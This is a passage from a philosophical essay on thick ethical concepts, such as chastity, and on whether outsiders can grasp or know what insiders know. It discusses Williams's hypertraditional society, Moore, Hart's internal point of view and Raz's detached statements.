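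Both work better when Ruth has a similar concern of her own. Before her father died, he asked her not to read his diaries, and she has never opened them, although he would not know and nobody would suffer. So she knows what it is like to think that a completely private act would break faith with someone, and she can see why the widow's letters count as unfaithful even though nothing else happened.

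Such an analogy can also mislead Ruth. She would have read the diaries with a clear conscience if her father had changed his mind. So when a wife in the town takes a lover with her husband's permission, Ruth expects people to go on calling the wife chaste. Instead, they say that the husband had no power to release her, because she made her vow to God as well. Ruth therefore has to revise her understanding of chastity as something that spouses owe each other. Victor's mistakes about cruelty left him with one more exception to write down, but Ruth learns something from hers about the other cases too, including the nun, whose vow never involved a husband.

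Ruth found out that she had misunderstood the townspeople's concern only because she made a prediction and it failed. Imagining that concern feels much the same whether she has it right or not. An outsider who never tested her understanding on new cases could be quite sure that she had grasped the point of a concept while really using a concept of her own.

### Engaged and disengaged grasp

A. W. Moore (2006), in *Maxims and thick ethical concepts*, distinguishes an engaged grasp of a concept from a disengaged one. The townswoman's grasp of chastity is engaged because she understands the concept and is prepared to apply it herself, both in what she says and in how she lives. Ruth's is disengaged because she understands the concept but is not prepared to apply it in her own voice.

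These terms assume that both women grasp the same concept, which one might doubt. When both judge the widow unchaste, the townswoman goes on to reproach her or to feel ashamed of her own past letters, while Ruth goes on to expect a scandal. If a concept depends on what people do with it, as Wittgenstein's followers tend to think, these may be two concepts that happen to apply to the same people. Ruth also seems to defer to the townspeople in a way that they do not defer to one another. A townswoman can believe that the whole town is wrong about the widow. Ruth cannot believe this if her concept is really "what they call chaste", because then the town's usage settles the matter.

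Moore's earlier paper *Williams on Ethics, Knowledge and Reflection* contains a good reply. Moore says that people who reflect on their values and find they no longer hold them can still understand their old outlook and its concepts, as an anthropologist or a historian can. Suppose a townswoman stops believing in chastity at forty. She remembers condemning the widow and why she did it, and if someone describes a new case, she knows what she would once have said about it. If a disengaged grasp were a grasp of some other concept, she would have exchanged one concept for another without noticing, and it would be hard to say what she had given up.

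Queloz points out that we can even take the ethnographic stance towards ourselves, by suspending our response to our own reasons and looking at them as an outsider would. A townswoman might do this while explaining to Ruth why the letters matter, then condemn the widow again an hour later. It would be strange to say that she had changed concepts twice in one afternoon.

Ruth is also less dependent on the town's verdicts than the phrase "what they call chaste" suggests. If people condemn the widow for her letters but excuse the mayor for similar ones, Ruth can tell that they are applying their own standards inconsistently. She can follow a preacher who argues that a husband who ignores his wife is as unchaste as one who deceives her, and she can judge whether the argument should persuade people who care about what the townspeople care about. But sometimes two ways of extending a word fit the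 concern behind it equally well. Then the townspeople have to decide what they care about more, and their decision helps to settle what "chaste" will cover. Ruth can try to predict the decision, but she can't take part in it. This seems a better account of what she lacks than the claim that she has the wrong concept.

Moore also argues against separability by pointing to people who have lost an outlook. If chastity were a neutral description with approval attached, someone who lost the approval could keep the description and go on sorting people by it. Kirchin reports Moore's observation that people neither do this nor try to, because the concern they lost was their reason for sorting people that way. Kirchin adds that when we speak of the medieval concept of valour, we refer to other people's concept and are not using a neutral replacement. Moore's observation is weaker evidence than it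 looks, because Hare could reply that people stop making all sorts of distinctions once they see no use in them, including ones they could easily go on making.

### Repugnant and remote outlooks

Imaginative identification is hardest when an outsider finds an outlook repugnant. Philosophers who write about fiction speak of "imaginative resistance". Readers who accept a talking dog will often balk at a story that asks them to accept that it was right to kill a child for being a girl. Philosophers disagree about whether such readers cannot imagine this or only refuse to. An anthropologist, however, only has to imagine people to whom killing someone over SCHMABOO seems right, without imagining that it is right, and novelists and historians do this regularly.

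She may still imagine the insiders' concern badly. If contempt for disabled people lies behind SCHMABOO, the closest thing in her own experience may be some contempt that she is ashamed of and would rather not think about. She may then look for a more respectable explanation and decide that the insiders are afraid of contagion. This would make them easier to live with, but it would also lead her to expect, wrongly, that a man who lost a leg in an accident is exempt. Or she may give up on imagining their concern and rely on a list of past verdicts, in which case she is no better placed than Victor.

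An outsider may have nothing similar to draw on when an outlook is very remote, but remoteness alone need not prevent understanding. Williams distinguished ways of life that are real options for us from those that are not, and Kirchin explains that the distinction depends on whether we could live that way. Nobody today could live as a medieval knight, but one can still learn what knights admired and why. Understanding is harder when the insiders' concern grows out of an experience the outsider has never had. Informants can then tell him everything they know, and he may still not see why it matters so much to them. The American anthropologist Renato Rosaldo wrote that he understood the rage that Ilongot headhunters in the Philippines felt in their grief only after his wife died, though her death gave him no wish to take anyone's head.

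## Do the insiders have ethical knowledge that the observer lacks?

A townswoman who says the widow is no longer chaste seems to know something about her. She has read one of the letters, uses the word "chaste" as carefully as anyone in the town, and would take back what she said if the letters turned out to be forgeries. Ruth has read the letter too, and she predicted the verdict. But she won't say in her own voice that the widow is unchaste, and people don't normally refuse to say things they know. The townswoman may know something Ruth doesn't, or there may be nothing to know and the townspeople merely share a habit of disapproval.

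### The hypertraditional society

Williams thought that insiders can have ethical knowledge. To argue for this, he imagined a "hypertraditional" society, as homogeneous as possible, whose members all use the same thick concepts, never ask whether they should, and hardly ever reflect in general terms on what they do. Ruth's town would not qualify, because it has a preacher who argues about what chastity requires. Williams granted that many real traditional societies also question themselves to some extent, but he left this out so that he could consider the use of thick concepts separately from reflection on them.

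On the account of knowledge he adopts, a person knows something only if she believes it, it is true, and it is no accident that she got it right. Someone who looks at a die and sees a 6 knows that it has come up 6, roughly because if it had come up 4 she would have seen that and believed it instead. Someone who guesses 6 with her eyes shut might have the same true belief, but she would have believed it whatever the die showed.

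Williams uses F to stand for one of the society's thick concepts. Suppose the villagers apply it to, among others, a boy who starts eating before his grandfather has sat down. The headman says, "The boy is F." He believes it, but if the boy had waited, the headman would have noticed and not believed it. When he hears that the grandfather was ill and had told the boy to start, he takes the judgement back. So his belief depends on the facts much as the observer's belief about the die does. If a judgement like his can be true at all, he can know that it is true.

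### The headman and the school slang

There is an objection to calling the headman's statement "The boy is F" true. If it is true, an observer who thinks that hungry boys may eat when they like should be able to acknowledge this. But "The boy is F" should be true if and only if the boy is F, just as "It is raining" is true if and only if it is raining. Anyone who calls the headman's statement true therefore seems committed to saying that the boy is F. The observer isn't prepared to say that, since F is not one of his concepts.

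Williams replies that a rule may prevent someone from saying a thing without giving him any reason to doubt it. He imagines a school whose members call one of the buildings "Weeds". Only members may use the name, and outsiders understand this rule. An outsider who said "Robertson is at Weeds" would be passing himself off as a member. But he can report that Smith said it and add that what Smith said is true.

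This example shows less than it first appears to. The objection rests on the principle that nobody can correctly call a statement true unless he could say something *tantamount* to it himself. The outsider at the school can do this by using the building's ordinary name. The observer in the village has no such alternative, because "what they call F", like Ruth's "what they call chaste", depends on the insiders' own word. Williams admits the difference. He places the school at the near end of a series and the village at the far end. Between them are languages in which men and women use different names for the same thing. In each case, he says, a speaker must meet a condition to speak in a certain way. In the village the condition is belonging to the culture, and the observer doesn't meet it.

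The village may not belong in this series. The outsider would happily say "Weeds" if the school's rule allowed it, but no rule stops the observer from calling the boy F, and the villagers might be delighted to hear him do it. He holds back because he does not want to reproach a child for being hungry. Still, the reply may not need the analogy. If the observer held back because he thought the headman was wrong, he ought to be able to say what the headman had got wrong about the boy, and he can't. He would even correct another visitor who had misheard the story and thought that the villagers had no grounds for the word.

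### Why the villagers' knowledge depends on how little they claim

A blunter objection is that the headman's statement is false because the whole practice of calling boys F rests on a mistake. Williams accepts that outsiders can sometimes say this, for example about magic, where people can follow every local rule and still be wrong. If "The boy is F" implies that it is right to send him away from the table, then an observer who thinks it is wrong to send him away can reject the statement too. Hare's theory implies something like this, because on his view every thick judgement comes with an "ought" that applies everywhere.

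The villagers do think it all right to live as they do, in the sense that they live that way without qualms, but none of them has ever asked whether F is a good concept for judging boys by. Williams thinks we can understand their judgements in two ways. On what he calls the objectivist model, the villagers are trying in their local way to find out the truth about values, like the rest of us and perhaps other creatures. Their judgements then resemble opinions about the stars, which have implications that the people who hold them may never have considered and that a better astronomer can refute. On the nonobjectivist model, the judgements are part of a way of living that the villagers inhabit but never consciously built. Their judgements then do not contain answers to questions that nobody in the village has asked.

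Williams argues that the objectivist must be less willing than the nonobjectivist to credit the villagers with ethical knowledge, even though the objectivist believes in truths about values. On the objectivist model, when the headman calls the boy F, he commits himself to a great deal that he has never examined, and we have every reason to think that examining it would upset the village's use of the word. He is therefore very unlikely to know that the boy is F. On the nonobjectivist model, the headman commits himself only to what the village's own criteria cover, and he knows that the boy is F because he has checked that the boy meets them.

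An insider can know that something is F without knowing that the village is better off with F than with some other concept. Williams points out that the question whether a society has ethical knowledge could be about either kind of knowledge, and he grants the society knowledge only in particular judgements made with the concepts it already has.

An objectivist can complain that this makes knowledge too easy to attain. When the townswoman reproaches the widow, she surely thinks that the widow deserves it, and not merely that people here reproach such women. This is easy to overlook in the hypertraditional society, because its members have never met anyone who lives otherwise. Williams accepts that people extend their ethical notions to strangers once they meet them, but he holds that this shows what they aspire to, not that there is any objective truth for them to be right about. His position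 is consistent, but it makes his second model less convincing for Ruth's town than for the hypertraditional society, which he describes as artificial.

### What the observer is missing

Even if the headman does know that the boy is F, the school slang suggests that the observer knows it too. An outsider who hears that Robertson is at Weeds knows where to find him. If the village's concepts worked the same way, the observer would know what the headman knows and lack only the right to say it in the headman's words.

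Moore, in *Williams on Ethics, Knowledge and Reflection*, criticizes the analogy for this reason and offers another. In 1960 people knew that nobody had ever walked on the moon. We can see that they knew this and how they knew it, but we can't make the same judgement ourselves, because we live later. We can say that nobody had walked on the moon before 1969, but that is not quite what people knew in 1960, since their knowledge had nothing to do with 1969. Some philosophers would say that no sentence available to us now expresses what they knew. Similarly, we can recognize what the headman knows as knowledge but be unable to share it, because his ethical point of view is not ours.

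Moore admits that the analogy is imperfect, because we can still say, wrongly, that nobody has ever walked on the moon, whereas the observer can't sincerely call the boy F at all, even wrongly. The analogy also makes the observer's lack look rather small. We have lost a way of stating a fact about the moon, but we aren't ignorant of anything that happened there. Moore says that the observer can learn facts about the village and the meal that entail that the headman's judgement is true, while only mentioning the word F and never using it. If so, the observer doesn't lack any information about the boy that the headman could supply.

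Williams accepts that there can be pieces of knowledge that nobody can combine, and gives an example from perception. One surface appears as colour A to one kind of creature, as colour B to a second, and as C, which may not even be a colour, to a third. A skilled observer of each kind can know that the surface is as it appears to them, yet no creature knows that it is A and B and C. One could avoid this conclusion by taking "it is A" to mean "it is A to observers like us", but Williams doubts that such statements mean this.

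The comparison with colour helps the insiders only up to a point. A theory of light and eyes can explain why the surface looks different to different creatures, and it also justifies their perceptions by showing that they reliably guide each creature around the physical world. A social scientist might explain why the villagers have the concept F and show that it helps them find their way around their village. But people need some social world or other, and almost any settled set of concepts would help them get around in one. The explanation does not show that the villagers have a good way to live, which is what anyone who starts to have doubts about F will want to know.

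### How reflection can destroy knowledge

Suppose the villagers do begin to have doubts. Williams thinks that reflection typically disturbs or replaces traditional concepts. People who stop calling boys F are likely to argue instead about what is right or fair. He holds that the world does not guide these very general concepts closely enough to give people knowledge, except perhaps of a few vague truths, such as that one needs a special reason to kill somebody. If the villagers had knowledge before, they now have less of it. Williams therefore reaches the "notably un-Socratic conclusion" that in ethics reflection can destroy knowledge. Socrates thought this impossible, because he believed that nothing unreflective could have been knowledge in the first place.

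Moore reports that Williams, in later replies to his critics, used chastity as his example. Over the last two centuries or so, modern societies have given up the concept or drifted away from it. This change did not make anything that somebody's great-grandmother knew about her neighbours false, nor does it show that she never knew it. But her descendants no longer form beliefs of that kind, which puts them in Ruth's position with respect to their own family.

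People who reflect on chastity and abandon it have concluded that they should be doing something else. They differ from a cyclist who wobbles when she starts to think about how she balances, because thinking gets in her way but gives her no reason to stop cycling.

Moore argued against the doctrine in 1991, and he defends only part of it in his later paper. He considers an objection that he builds from Williams's own book on Descartes, which holds that knowledge is of what is there anyway. If so, when two people have knowledge that we can't combine, we should be able to explain how both pieces concern the same world. To explain this we have to stand back from both, which is already a kind of reflection. So it seems that their knowledge has to survive reflection to count as knowledge at all. Moore answers that the explanation must let us see that each person has knowledge, but it need not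 let us share it. This seems right, and it fits the case of Ruth, who can explain in detail why the townswoman is entitled to her verdict.

It is harder to show that people could not take the concept up again. Moore imagines a community that uses a thick concept to distinguish between people, believing that the distinction matches a genetic difference, and then discovers that there is no such difference. The concept is not false, since only beliefs can be, and their old judgements may still have been true. But the distinction now looks arbitrary to them, and they can't regain confidence in it while they remember why they gave it up. Moore contrasts this with Euclidean geometry, which we can still use for theoretical purposes after learning that physical space isn't Euclidean. A thick concept has no purely theoretical use, because using one means taking on commitments about what to do.

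Moore leaves open whether the "can't" here is psychological, social or something stronger, and he says he is much more sceptical about this aspect of the doctrine. His example also favours Williams, because in it reflection refutes a definite belief. It is less clear what belief about chastity reflection has refuted. A woman who enters a convent today usually knows how other people live and what they think of vows like hers, and some must have laughed at chastity when they were younger. Williams could reply that he is describing whole societies, which can't forget their alternatives on purpose, and that the convent is an option for her partly because most people have not chosen it. But her case suggests that reflection more often changes how people hold a concept than makes them unable to hold it.

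### Keeping the word without the conviction

Perhaps people who lose a conviction can keep the concept. If Hare was right that "chaste" has a neutral equivalent, a woman who gave up the values behind the word would still know who was chaste. Reflection would have destroyed her approval of chastity but not her knowledge. Moore agrees that if thick concepts had purely factual counterparts, the doctrine that reflection can destroy knowledge would be a needlessly paradoxical way of describing something innocuous. So anyone who is undecided about whether they have such counterparts should also be undecided about the doctrine.

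Another version of this reply does not rely on a neutral counterpart. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Foot compared a person who accepts the facts but refuses the thick word to someone who will not say of prunes what she has already said of dried plums. They are still prunes despite her refusal. The townswoman who stopped believing in chastity at forty can still tell who is chaste by imagining her old concern, and the widow has not changed. So the townswoman seems to still know that the widow is unchaste, and to have only become unwilling to say so.

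Williams would deny that former believers keep their ethical knowledge, since he thinks they come to see their earlier beliefs as the observer did, as knowledge they do not share. Whether he is right seems to depend on whether they still hold those beliefs, because knowledge requires belief. If a neighbour asks a former believer whether a widow is chaste, she can answer, "Not by the standards I was brought up with." If he asks whether she herself *believes* that the widow is unchaste, she will probably hesitate. She can still tell whether the concept applies, but she no longer thinks the answer bears on how to treat the widow. For Williams, giving people reasons to act is part of what makes a concept thick, so a belief that gives her no such reasons is not the belief she used to have. A philosopher who thinks the reasons come from elsewhere will say that it is the same belief and that she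 still knows it.

### Confidence

People who have lost ethical knowledge still have to live somehow, and most of them still have convictions. Williams proposes that we think of ethical conviction as confidence. He thinks it is a mistake to assume that conviction must be a kind of certainty, and telling people that they need certainty does not help them if they can't agree on what to be certain about. He also rejects the view that ethical convictions are decisions. People who are uncertain are uncertain what to decide, and a conviction has to come to a person in some way, which a mere choice does not.

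Confidence in this sense is mainly a social state. An individual can have it in a society that lacks it, but she will hold her values more self-consciously because nobody around her confirms them. Williams does not think philosophy can tell us how to produce confidence, because it is for psychology and social explanation to establish which institutions, upbringing and public discussion encourage it. Argument can strengthen or weaken it. A society could try to protect its confidence by suppressing argument, but he expects that this would usually fail, and that even if it worked it would sacrifice too much, since confidence is only one good among others.

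Kirchin finds this somewhat too pessimistic, and says that J. E. J. Altham, Miranda Fricker and others agree. He sees no reason why meeting other ways of life should only weaken people's hold on their own concepts. After the first shock, someone might compare how much pain each society causes, whom it marginalizes, what art and medicine it produces and how long its members live. She might end up more confident in her own concepts and better able to criticize those of others. Kirchin also takes from Altham the worry that if a society treats a few ethical claims as knowledge, such as the one about killing, people may have less confidence in all the others, because they have in effect labelled them second-rate.

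The optimistic reply is true, but Williams claimed only that reflection *can* destroy knowledge, and he did not think that it had to weaken confidence. The person in Kirchin's example gains confidence that her concepts are good ones to have. Williams considered a similar project, which was to show from facts about human needs which kind of social life would be best. He doubted that it would succeed, since human nature probably leaves many ways of life open. But if it did, he thought, it would show people which thick concepts to use. It would not turn their particular judgements into knowledge, because many of those were knowledge already.

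Altham's worry seems more damaging. A townswoman who learns to describe her views on murder as knowledge but her views on chastity as confidence gains a reason to apologize for her views on chastity. Perhaps confidence lasts best among people who do not think of it as confidence.

### Judging at a distance

An observer can grant that insiders have ethical knowledge without approving of them. Williams thinks people are confused when they say the observer must at least refrain from judging, because a rule that everybody should tolerate everybody else's values is itself a moral rule meant to apply to everybody. Disapproval also does not show that an outsider has misunderstood. People who do not practise human sacrifice may describe it differently from those who do, but their horror at the deliberate killing of a captive is not an anthropological mistake.

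Williams does accept what he calls the relativism of distance. A confrontation between two outlooks is real if both are real options for some group, whose members could live by either in their actual circumstances without deceiving themselves. It is notional if at least one outlook, such as a medieval knight's today, is not a real option for anyone who knows about both. In a notional confrontation, Williams thinks, we can reasonably stop asking whether the other outlook as a whole is right or wrong. Science is different, because a theory that nobody can now seriously accept, such as the theory that burning things give off a substance called phlogiston, is still false.

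Ruth can't use this to avoid judging the town. Williams holds that distance in space alone no longer makes a confrontation notional, since today's cultures all have to deal with one another. In any case, people move to and from the town every year. She can consistently say both that the townswoman is right to call the widow unchaste and that the widow would be better off if nobody used the word.

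Time makes more difference, but Williams is unsure whether it puts past ideas of justice beyond ethical judgement. Modern ideas of justice descend from those of past societies, so we may still be in a real confrontation with the defenders of medieval hierarchy, even though we could not live as they did. Kirchin asks why justice should be special, since people in the Middle Ages also had ideas of kindness and bravery that differ from ours but resemble them. If resemblance and descent are enough for a real confrontation, much less of the past lies beyond ethical judgement than Williams supposed.

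### Taking the insiders' word for it

People learn much of what they know from others, so an observer might hope to get the insiders' knowledge that way too. Suppose a townsman comes home after a year at sea, and the townswoman tells him that the widow is no longer chaste. He has not seen the letters, but the townswoman is reliable and he believes her, so now he knows it too. Ruth hears the same sentence from the same woman and trusts her just as much. It is not immediately clear why Ruth should learn less than he does.

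People can also gain knowledge by trusting others, which makes the question harder. If a colour-blind man's sister tells him that the berries are red, he can know that they are red, tell other people, and pick them for that reason, even though he can't see what she sees. If he can gain this knowledge by trusting her, perhaps an observer can gain ethical knowledge by trusting insiders whose values he doesn't share.

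The colour-blind man, though, does not object to sorting berries by colour. He wants ripe ones, and he is happy to call them red in his own voice. Ruth already trusts the townswoman to judge whom the word "chaste" fits, but to share her belief about the widow, Ruth would also have to accept that chastity is worth caring about. On Williams's account this is a question for reflection, and the townswoman has no knowledge of the answer to pass on. An objectivist may reply that if there are truths about what is worth caring about, some people may be better judges of them than others, and it could be sensible to rely on those people as one relies on an astronomer.

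Ruth might still try to care about chastity on trust, as some converts do because they admire a priest or a grandmother. If she succeeded, she would begin to see the widow's letters as a betrayal, and she would have become an insider. If she failed, she would be repeating a word she had no use for.

While Ruth remains an observer, trusting the townswoman can give her only the knowledge that the woman's statement is true. A friend at home who has never visited the town can then learn from Ruth that the townspeople are right, by their own standards, to call the widow unchaste. The friend will know this about as well as Ruth does, although she has no idea what the townspeople would say about another widow.

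## Can someone speak from inside a moral or legal outlook without accepting it?

When Ruth tells her friend at home that the townspeople are right, by their own standards, to call the widow unchaste, she is describing the town. But people in the town also ask her for advice. Clara, who is newly married and takes chastity seriously, has had a warm letter from an old admirer. She asks Ruth, who has studied these matters for years, whether she may answer it. "Don't," says Ruth. "It would be unchaste." Ruth still thinks chastity is a matter of taste, and Clara knows this. Yet Ruth has not lied to her, and she has done more than report what the neighbours would say.

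A lawyer may tell a client that he must declare a gift to the tax office even if she thinks the tax is absurd. Philosophers of law have thought a good deal about such remarks because lawyers make them every day.

### The driver and the people who watch him

Most of this discussion starts from a distinction that the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart draws in *Law as the Union of Primary and Secondary Rules*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961). Hart was arguing against the theory that having a legal obligation means being likely to suffer if one disobeys. If a gunman demands a man's money, we may say that the man "was obliged" to hand it over, but not that he "had an obligation" to. A man who has an obligation to report for military service still has it after he has bribed the police and runs no risk of punishment. Hart's point also holds for chastity. If "unchaste" meant "likely to bring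 reproach", letters that nobody ever found could not be unchaste.

People who accept a rule and use it to guide what they do take what Hart called the internal point of view. A driver who accepts the rule about traffic lights stops because the light is red, and thinks drivers who don't stop deserve criticism.

Someone who watched a junction for a month and recorded only what happened there would find that when the light turns red, the cars will very probably stop. He would treat the red light as a sign that they will stop, as clouds are a sign of rain, whereas the drivers treat it as a signal *to* stop, and so as a reason for stopping. Hart allows that such an observer may predict hostile reactions fairly well, perhaps well enough to live among the people he watches without getting into trouble. But he cannot describe them as following a rule, because he has left out how they see their own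 conduct.

Another observer, who also doesn't accept the rule, can report that the drivers do. She mentions their point of view without taking it. In the next chapter, *The Foundations of a Legal System*, Hart says that someone who accepts the system typically makes internal statements, such as "It is the law that ...", while an observer typically makes external ones, such as "In England they recognize as law whatever the Queen in Parliament enacts".

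Victor, who tried to learn "cruel" from a record of acts and verdicts, is much like the man at the junction, and Ruth is usually like the woman who reports what the drivers accept. But Hart and McDowell make different objections. McDowell thought that an outsider like Victor would make mistakes about new cases. Hart's objection is that the man at the junction could be right about every red light and still miss what the light means to the drivers. This objection does not depend on shapelessness, since redness is a plainly neutral pattern.

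### Accepting a rule without approving of it

In *What Is the Internal Point of View?*, Shapiro argues that a person can belong to a community without taking the internal point of view. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes described a "bad man" who cares about the law only because he wants to avoid its penalties. He belongs to the community but does not accept its rules, so Hart counts his point of view as external. Ruth's town surely has such people. A young man there who stays away from married women only because he fears gossip has heard the word "chaste" all his life, and he may predict its use better than Ruth does.

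Shapiro also denies that accepting a rule means thinking it morally right. On his reading, a person accepts a rule if he intends to follow it, criticizes others who break it, doesn't object when others do the same, and uses words like "ought" and "wrong" in these criticisms. Hart said that people may do all this out of long-term self-interest, concern for others, habit, or a wish to do as others do, and may even see that the rule is morally objectionable. Shapiro adds that a judge might apply the law only for the pay. *The Concept of Law* explains the existence of legal systems by officials' attitude, but the exact nature of that attitude is still disputed, and according to *The Internal Point of View* (2023) there is still no adequate account of it.

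If Shapiro is right, Hart's distinction between participants and observers differs from Williams's distinction between people who share a community's values and people who don't. Suppose Ruth takes a job at the town's school, which forbids pupils to write to married people. She keeps the rule herself, scolds pupils who break it and tells them they ought to know better, all to earn her wages. On Shapiro's account she now accepts the rule, even though she values chastity no more than before.

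A teacher who doesn't disapprove of unchastity can still sincerely tell a pupil that he has broken a school rule. But if she called him unchaste in the tone the other teachers use, she would be faking disapproval. People don't expect a judge's verdict to reveal his private opinion of the law, because his job is to apply it. Someone who calls another person unchaste usually isn't speaking in an official role, so listeners take the judgement to be her own.

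### The vegetarian's friend and the Catholic expert

Neither of Hart's two kinds of statement covers what Ruth said to Clara. She did not accept the standard she was applying, so her statement wasn't internal in his sense, and she did not state that other people accept it. Hart came close to noticing this gap when he remarked that one vivid way to teach Roman law is to speak as if it were still in force and to solve problems in its terms. For example, a teacher may ask who owns the baby of a slave woman when one man owns her and another has the right to her work. The teacher says that the child belongs to the woman's owner and corrects any student who gives the other answer, though nobody in the room thinks that anyone can own a child.

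Joseph Raz, an Israeli legal philosopher who had studied under Hart, gave such statements a name and a theory. In *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975) he imagined going to a dinner party with a vegetarian friend and telling him, "You should not eat this dish. It contains meat." Raz, in the example, is not a vegetarian, and he neither believes nor claims that the meat is a reason against eating the dish. He is telling his friend what he should do from a vegetarian's point of view, and his friend understands this. Raz called this kind of statement detached. If another vegetarian used the same words to say what she believed, her statement would be committed.

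*Detached Statements* (McBride 2017) takes Raz's other example as a starting point. An Orthodox Jew who doesn't know much about the law of his religion asks a Catholic friend, who is an expert in rabbinical law, what he should do, and the friend tells him. Both men know that the Catholic does not think his friend is really bound by this law.

Raz pointed out that the Catholic's answer need not be a report of what Orthodox Jews believe. The question may be so obscure that nobody has formed a belief about it, and he can still work out the right answer. He may even give an answer that most Orthodox Jews would reject at first, because they haven't noticed a text that he has.

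The Catholic's answer might instead be a conditional, "If you are an Orthodox Jew, you should do this." Raz rejected this reading, and McBride considers several objections to it. One difficulty is that the friend *is* an Orthodox Jew, so if the Catholic believed the conditional, he would have to conclude that his friend really should do it, which he doesn't believe. A better conditional would be "If rabbinical law is binding, you should do this." The Catholic can accept that one because he thinks rabbinical law isn't binding. It is hard to tell how much this differs from Raz's own view, which is that a detached speaker says how things are as if the point of view were valid. The main difference may be that the Orthodox friend already takes the law to be binding, so he would find it odd to hear this raised as a hypothesis.

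### What Hart accepted and what he did not

Raz needed the idea of a detached statement partly because he thought people claim so much when they make committed ones. On his view, as Bix (2023) sets it out, a law has authority if its existence gives people a "protected reason", which is a reason to do as the law requires together with a reason to disregard certain considerations against doing so. A driver who accepts the law's authority has a reason to stop at a red light at three in the morning, and also a reason not to act on the thought that nobody is coming. Raz argued that when officials say in earnest that people have legal duties, they are making moral claims. Yet lawyers and law professors routinely talk about legal duties without making any such claim. Raz credited the basic idea of detached statements to the Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen, who observed that even an anarchist could be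 a professor of law and describe the law as a system of valid norms.

In *Essays on Bentham* (1982) and the introduction to a collection of essays published the next year, Hart agreed that his original division had been too simple and that people do speak from points of view they don't share. But he did not agree that committed legal statements are moral claims. According to Hart, a judge who says that a tenant has a duty to repair the roof may be speaking in a narrower and more technical way. The judge is stating what the law demands of the tenant, and need not think that the tenant has any moral reason to do it.

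Hart's concession raises a difficulty for one interpretation of his earlier work. Shapiro reads him as holding that internal statements don't state facts, and notes that the legal philosopher Kevin Toh reads him similarly. On this view, someone who says that the law forbids vehicles in the park is like an umpire who calls "Out!" He expresses his acceptance of the tests by which officials identify law, and his judgement that this rule passes them. But if the words get their meaning from expressing acceptance, it is unclear what they mean when the speaker doesn't accept those tests. On this reading, Hart seems to need a separate account of the lawyer who thinks the tax is absurd.

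This difficulty may only show that acceptance is not part of the meaning. Shapiro himself says that one need not go as far as Hart, and that it is enough if legal statements characteristically express approval or condemnation. Mullins, in *Detachment and Deontic Language in Law*, treats detachment as a matter of implicature, or what a remark suggests without stating. "Some of the guests have left" suggests that others are still there, but the speaker can add that they have all gone. Similarly, someone who says "You mustn't park here" usually suggests that she accepts the rule. Her statement is detached if she cancels that suggestion, perhaps by adding that the rule is ridiculous, or if the circumstances already make it clear that she doesn't intend it.

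Detached statements may not be a special kind of statement. Perhaps "You should not eat this dish" always means that eating it would go against some standard, and the listener works out which standard from the context. Then Raz and a vegetarian who both said this at the dinner party would mean the same thing and differ only in what they think of the standard. This account is simpler than Raz's and seems adequate for rules. It helps less with a word such as "chaste", because a listener who knows that Ruth is applying the town's standard still has to understand what that standard is.

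### May the observer call the boy F?

Williams's claim that his observer cannot call the boy F in his own person is compatible with Raz's claim that speakers can use the language of people whose outlook they don't share. Williams denies the observer only the committed use of the word, and Raz's speakers don't use their words that way either. Williams also allows the observer to take part in the insiders' discussions, which would be very awkward if he could use the word only in reports. In a version of Raz's example with a thick word, a boy who grew up abroad visits his grandfather in the village, and the observer can whisper to him, "Wait until he sits down, or you'll be F."

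So Ruth can do more than report "what they call chaste", a phrase that seemed to tie her to the town's verdicts. She can say to Clara, "They all think it's fine, but if you think about what a vow is for, it's unchaste," and mean it in the same way the Catholic means his unpopular answer, while still leaving aside what she thinks of chastity herself.

Raz's examples show that a detached speaker keeps the evaluation and speaks as someone who makes it would speak. "Should" has hardly any descriptive content, so if the dinner guest had taken the evaluation out of "You should not eat this dish", he would have had almost nothing left to say. Yet his friend learned something definite from him. Hare might think that Ruth, in using "unchaste" without disapproving of anything, has removed the disapproval and kept a neutral description, as he always said one could. But she can do what the guest did,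 whether or not the word has a neutral equivalent.

Williams's internalism about reasons implies that the vegetarian at the dinner party has a reason to refuse the dish because of his own concerns. A guest who agreed with Williams could therefore say "You should not eat this dish" sincerely, rather than as a detached statement. The Orthodox Jew's case is less clear, because the Catholic thinks that his friend's reasons depend partly on a mistake about God. Ruth, too, can sincerely say that Clara has a reason not to answer the letter. But thick words also apply to people who don't share the values behind them. The townswomen will call the widow unchaste even if she stopped caring about chastity long ago. Ruth can't reinterpret that judgement as a claim about the widow's own reasons, so she can make it only as a detached statement.

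A detached statement depends on listeners knowing whose point of view the speaker has taken. Clara knows whose point of view Ruth has taken, but Ruth's friend at home would have heard a reproach. Some words make the point of view clear even to strangers. If a Catholic tells a stranger that cheeseburgers aren't kosher, the stranger won't conclude that the Catholic keeps kosher, because people know these are Jewish rules. Nearly all English speakers once used "chaste" in earnest, which may be why it still sounds like the speaker's own judgement.

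Speaking from someone else's point of view also has effects that a report doesn't have. *Legal Statements* gives the example of a person who says "You cannot park here" merely to describe the rule, not to guide the driver. The Catholic expert's friend, by contrast, wants to know what to do and will presumably act on the answer. The expert can be comfortable with this as long as he thinks the religion does his friend no harm. Suppose Clara's husband began to beat her, and she asked Ruth whether it would be unchaste to move in with a male cousin for safety. Ruth might know that the town's answer was yes. She would probably still refuse to say "It would be unchaste", and would instead tell Clara that people would call it that but she should go anyway.

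The objection that the observer can't call the headman's judgement true, because he has no equivalent of his own, also depends on whether a detached statement says the same thing as a committed one. If the insiders' endorsement is only an implicature of "F", as Mullins proposes for legal language, then when the observer whispers to the visiting boy, he says exactly what the headman says, and the objection fails. If the endorsement is part of what "F" means, the observer tells the boy only how things stand from the village's point of view, which is less than the headman claims.

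### Rules that one can apply without knowing why

The observer's competence must involve more than the ability to make detached statements, because an outsider can make them without understanding much. Victor could tell a visitor that flogging the horse would be cruel. He would be speaking from the villagers' point of view, and in this case he would be right, but he would be reading the answer off his list.

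An outsider can often say what a law requires without understanding its purpose. Hart noted that a community can remove doubts about its rules by treating a list or text as authoritative, such as an inscription on a public monument. A stranger who can read the inscription can then tell people what the rules require, usually without knowing why anyone wanted them. Some rules have no known point even for those who accept them. Jewish tradition recognizes commandments whose reasons are not evident, such as the ban on wearing wool and linen woven together. A Catholic expert in Jewish law can inspect his Jewish friend's coat and say "You shouldn't wear this" without knowing what is wrong with the mixture, and his friend may not know either.

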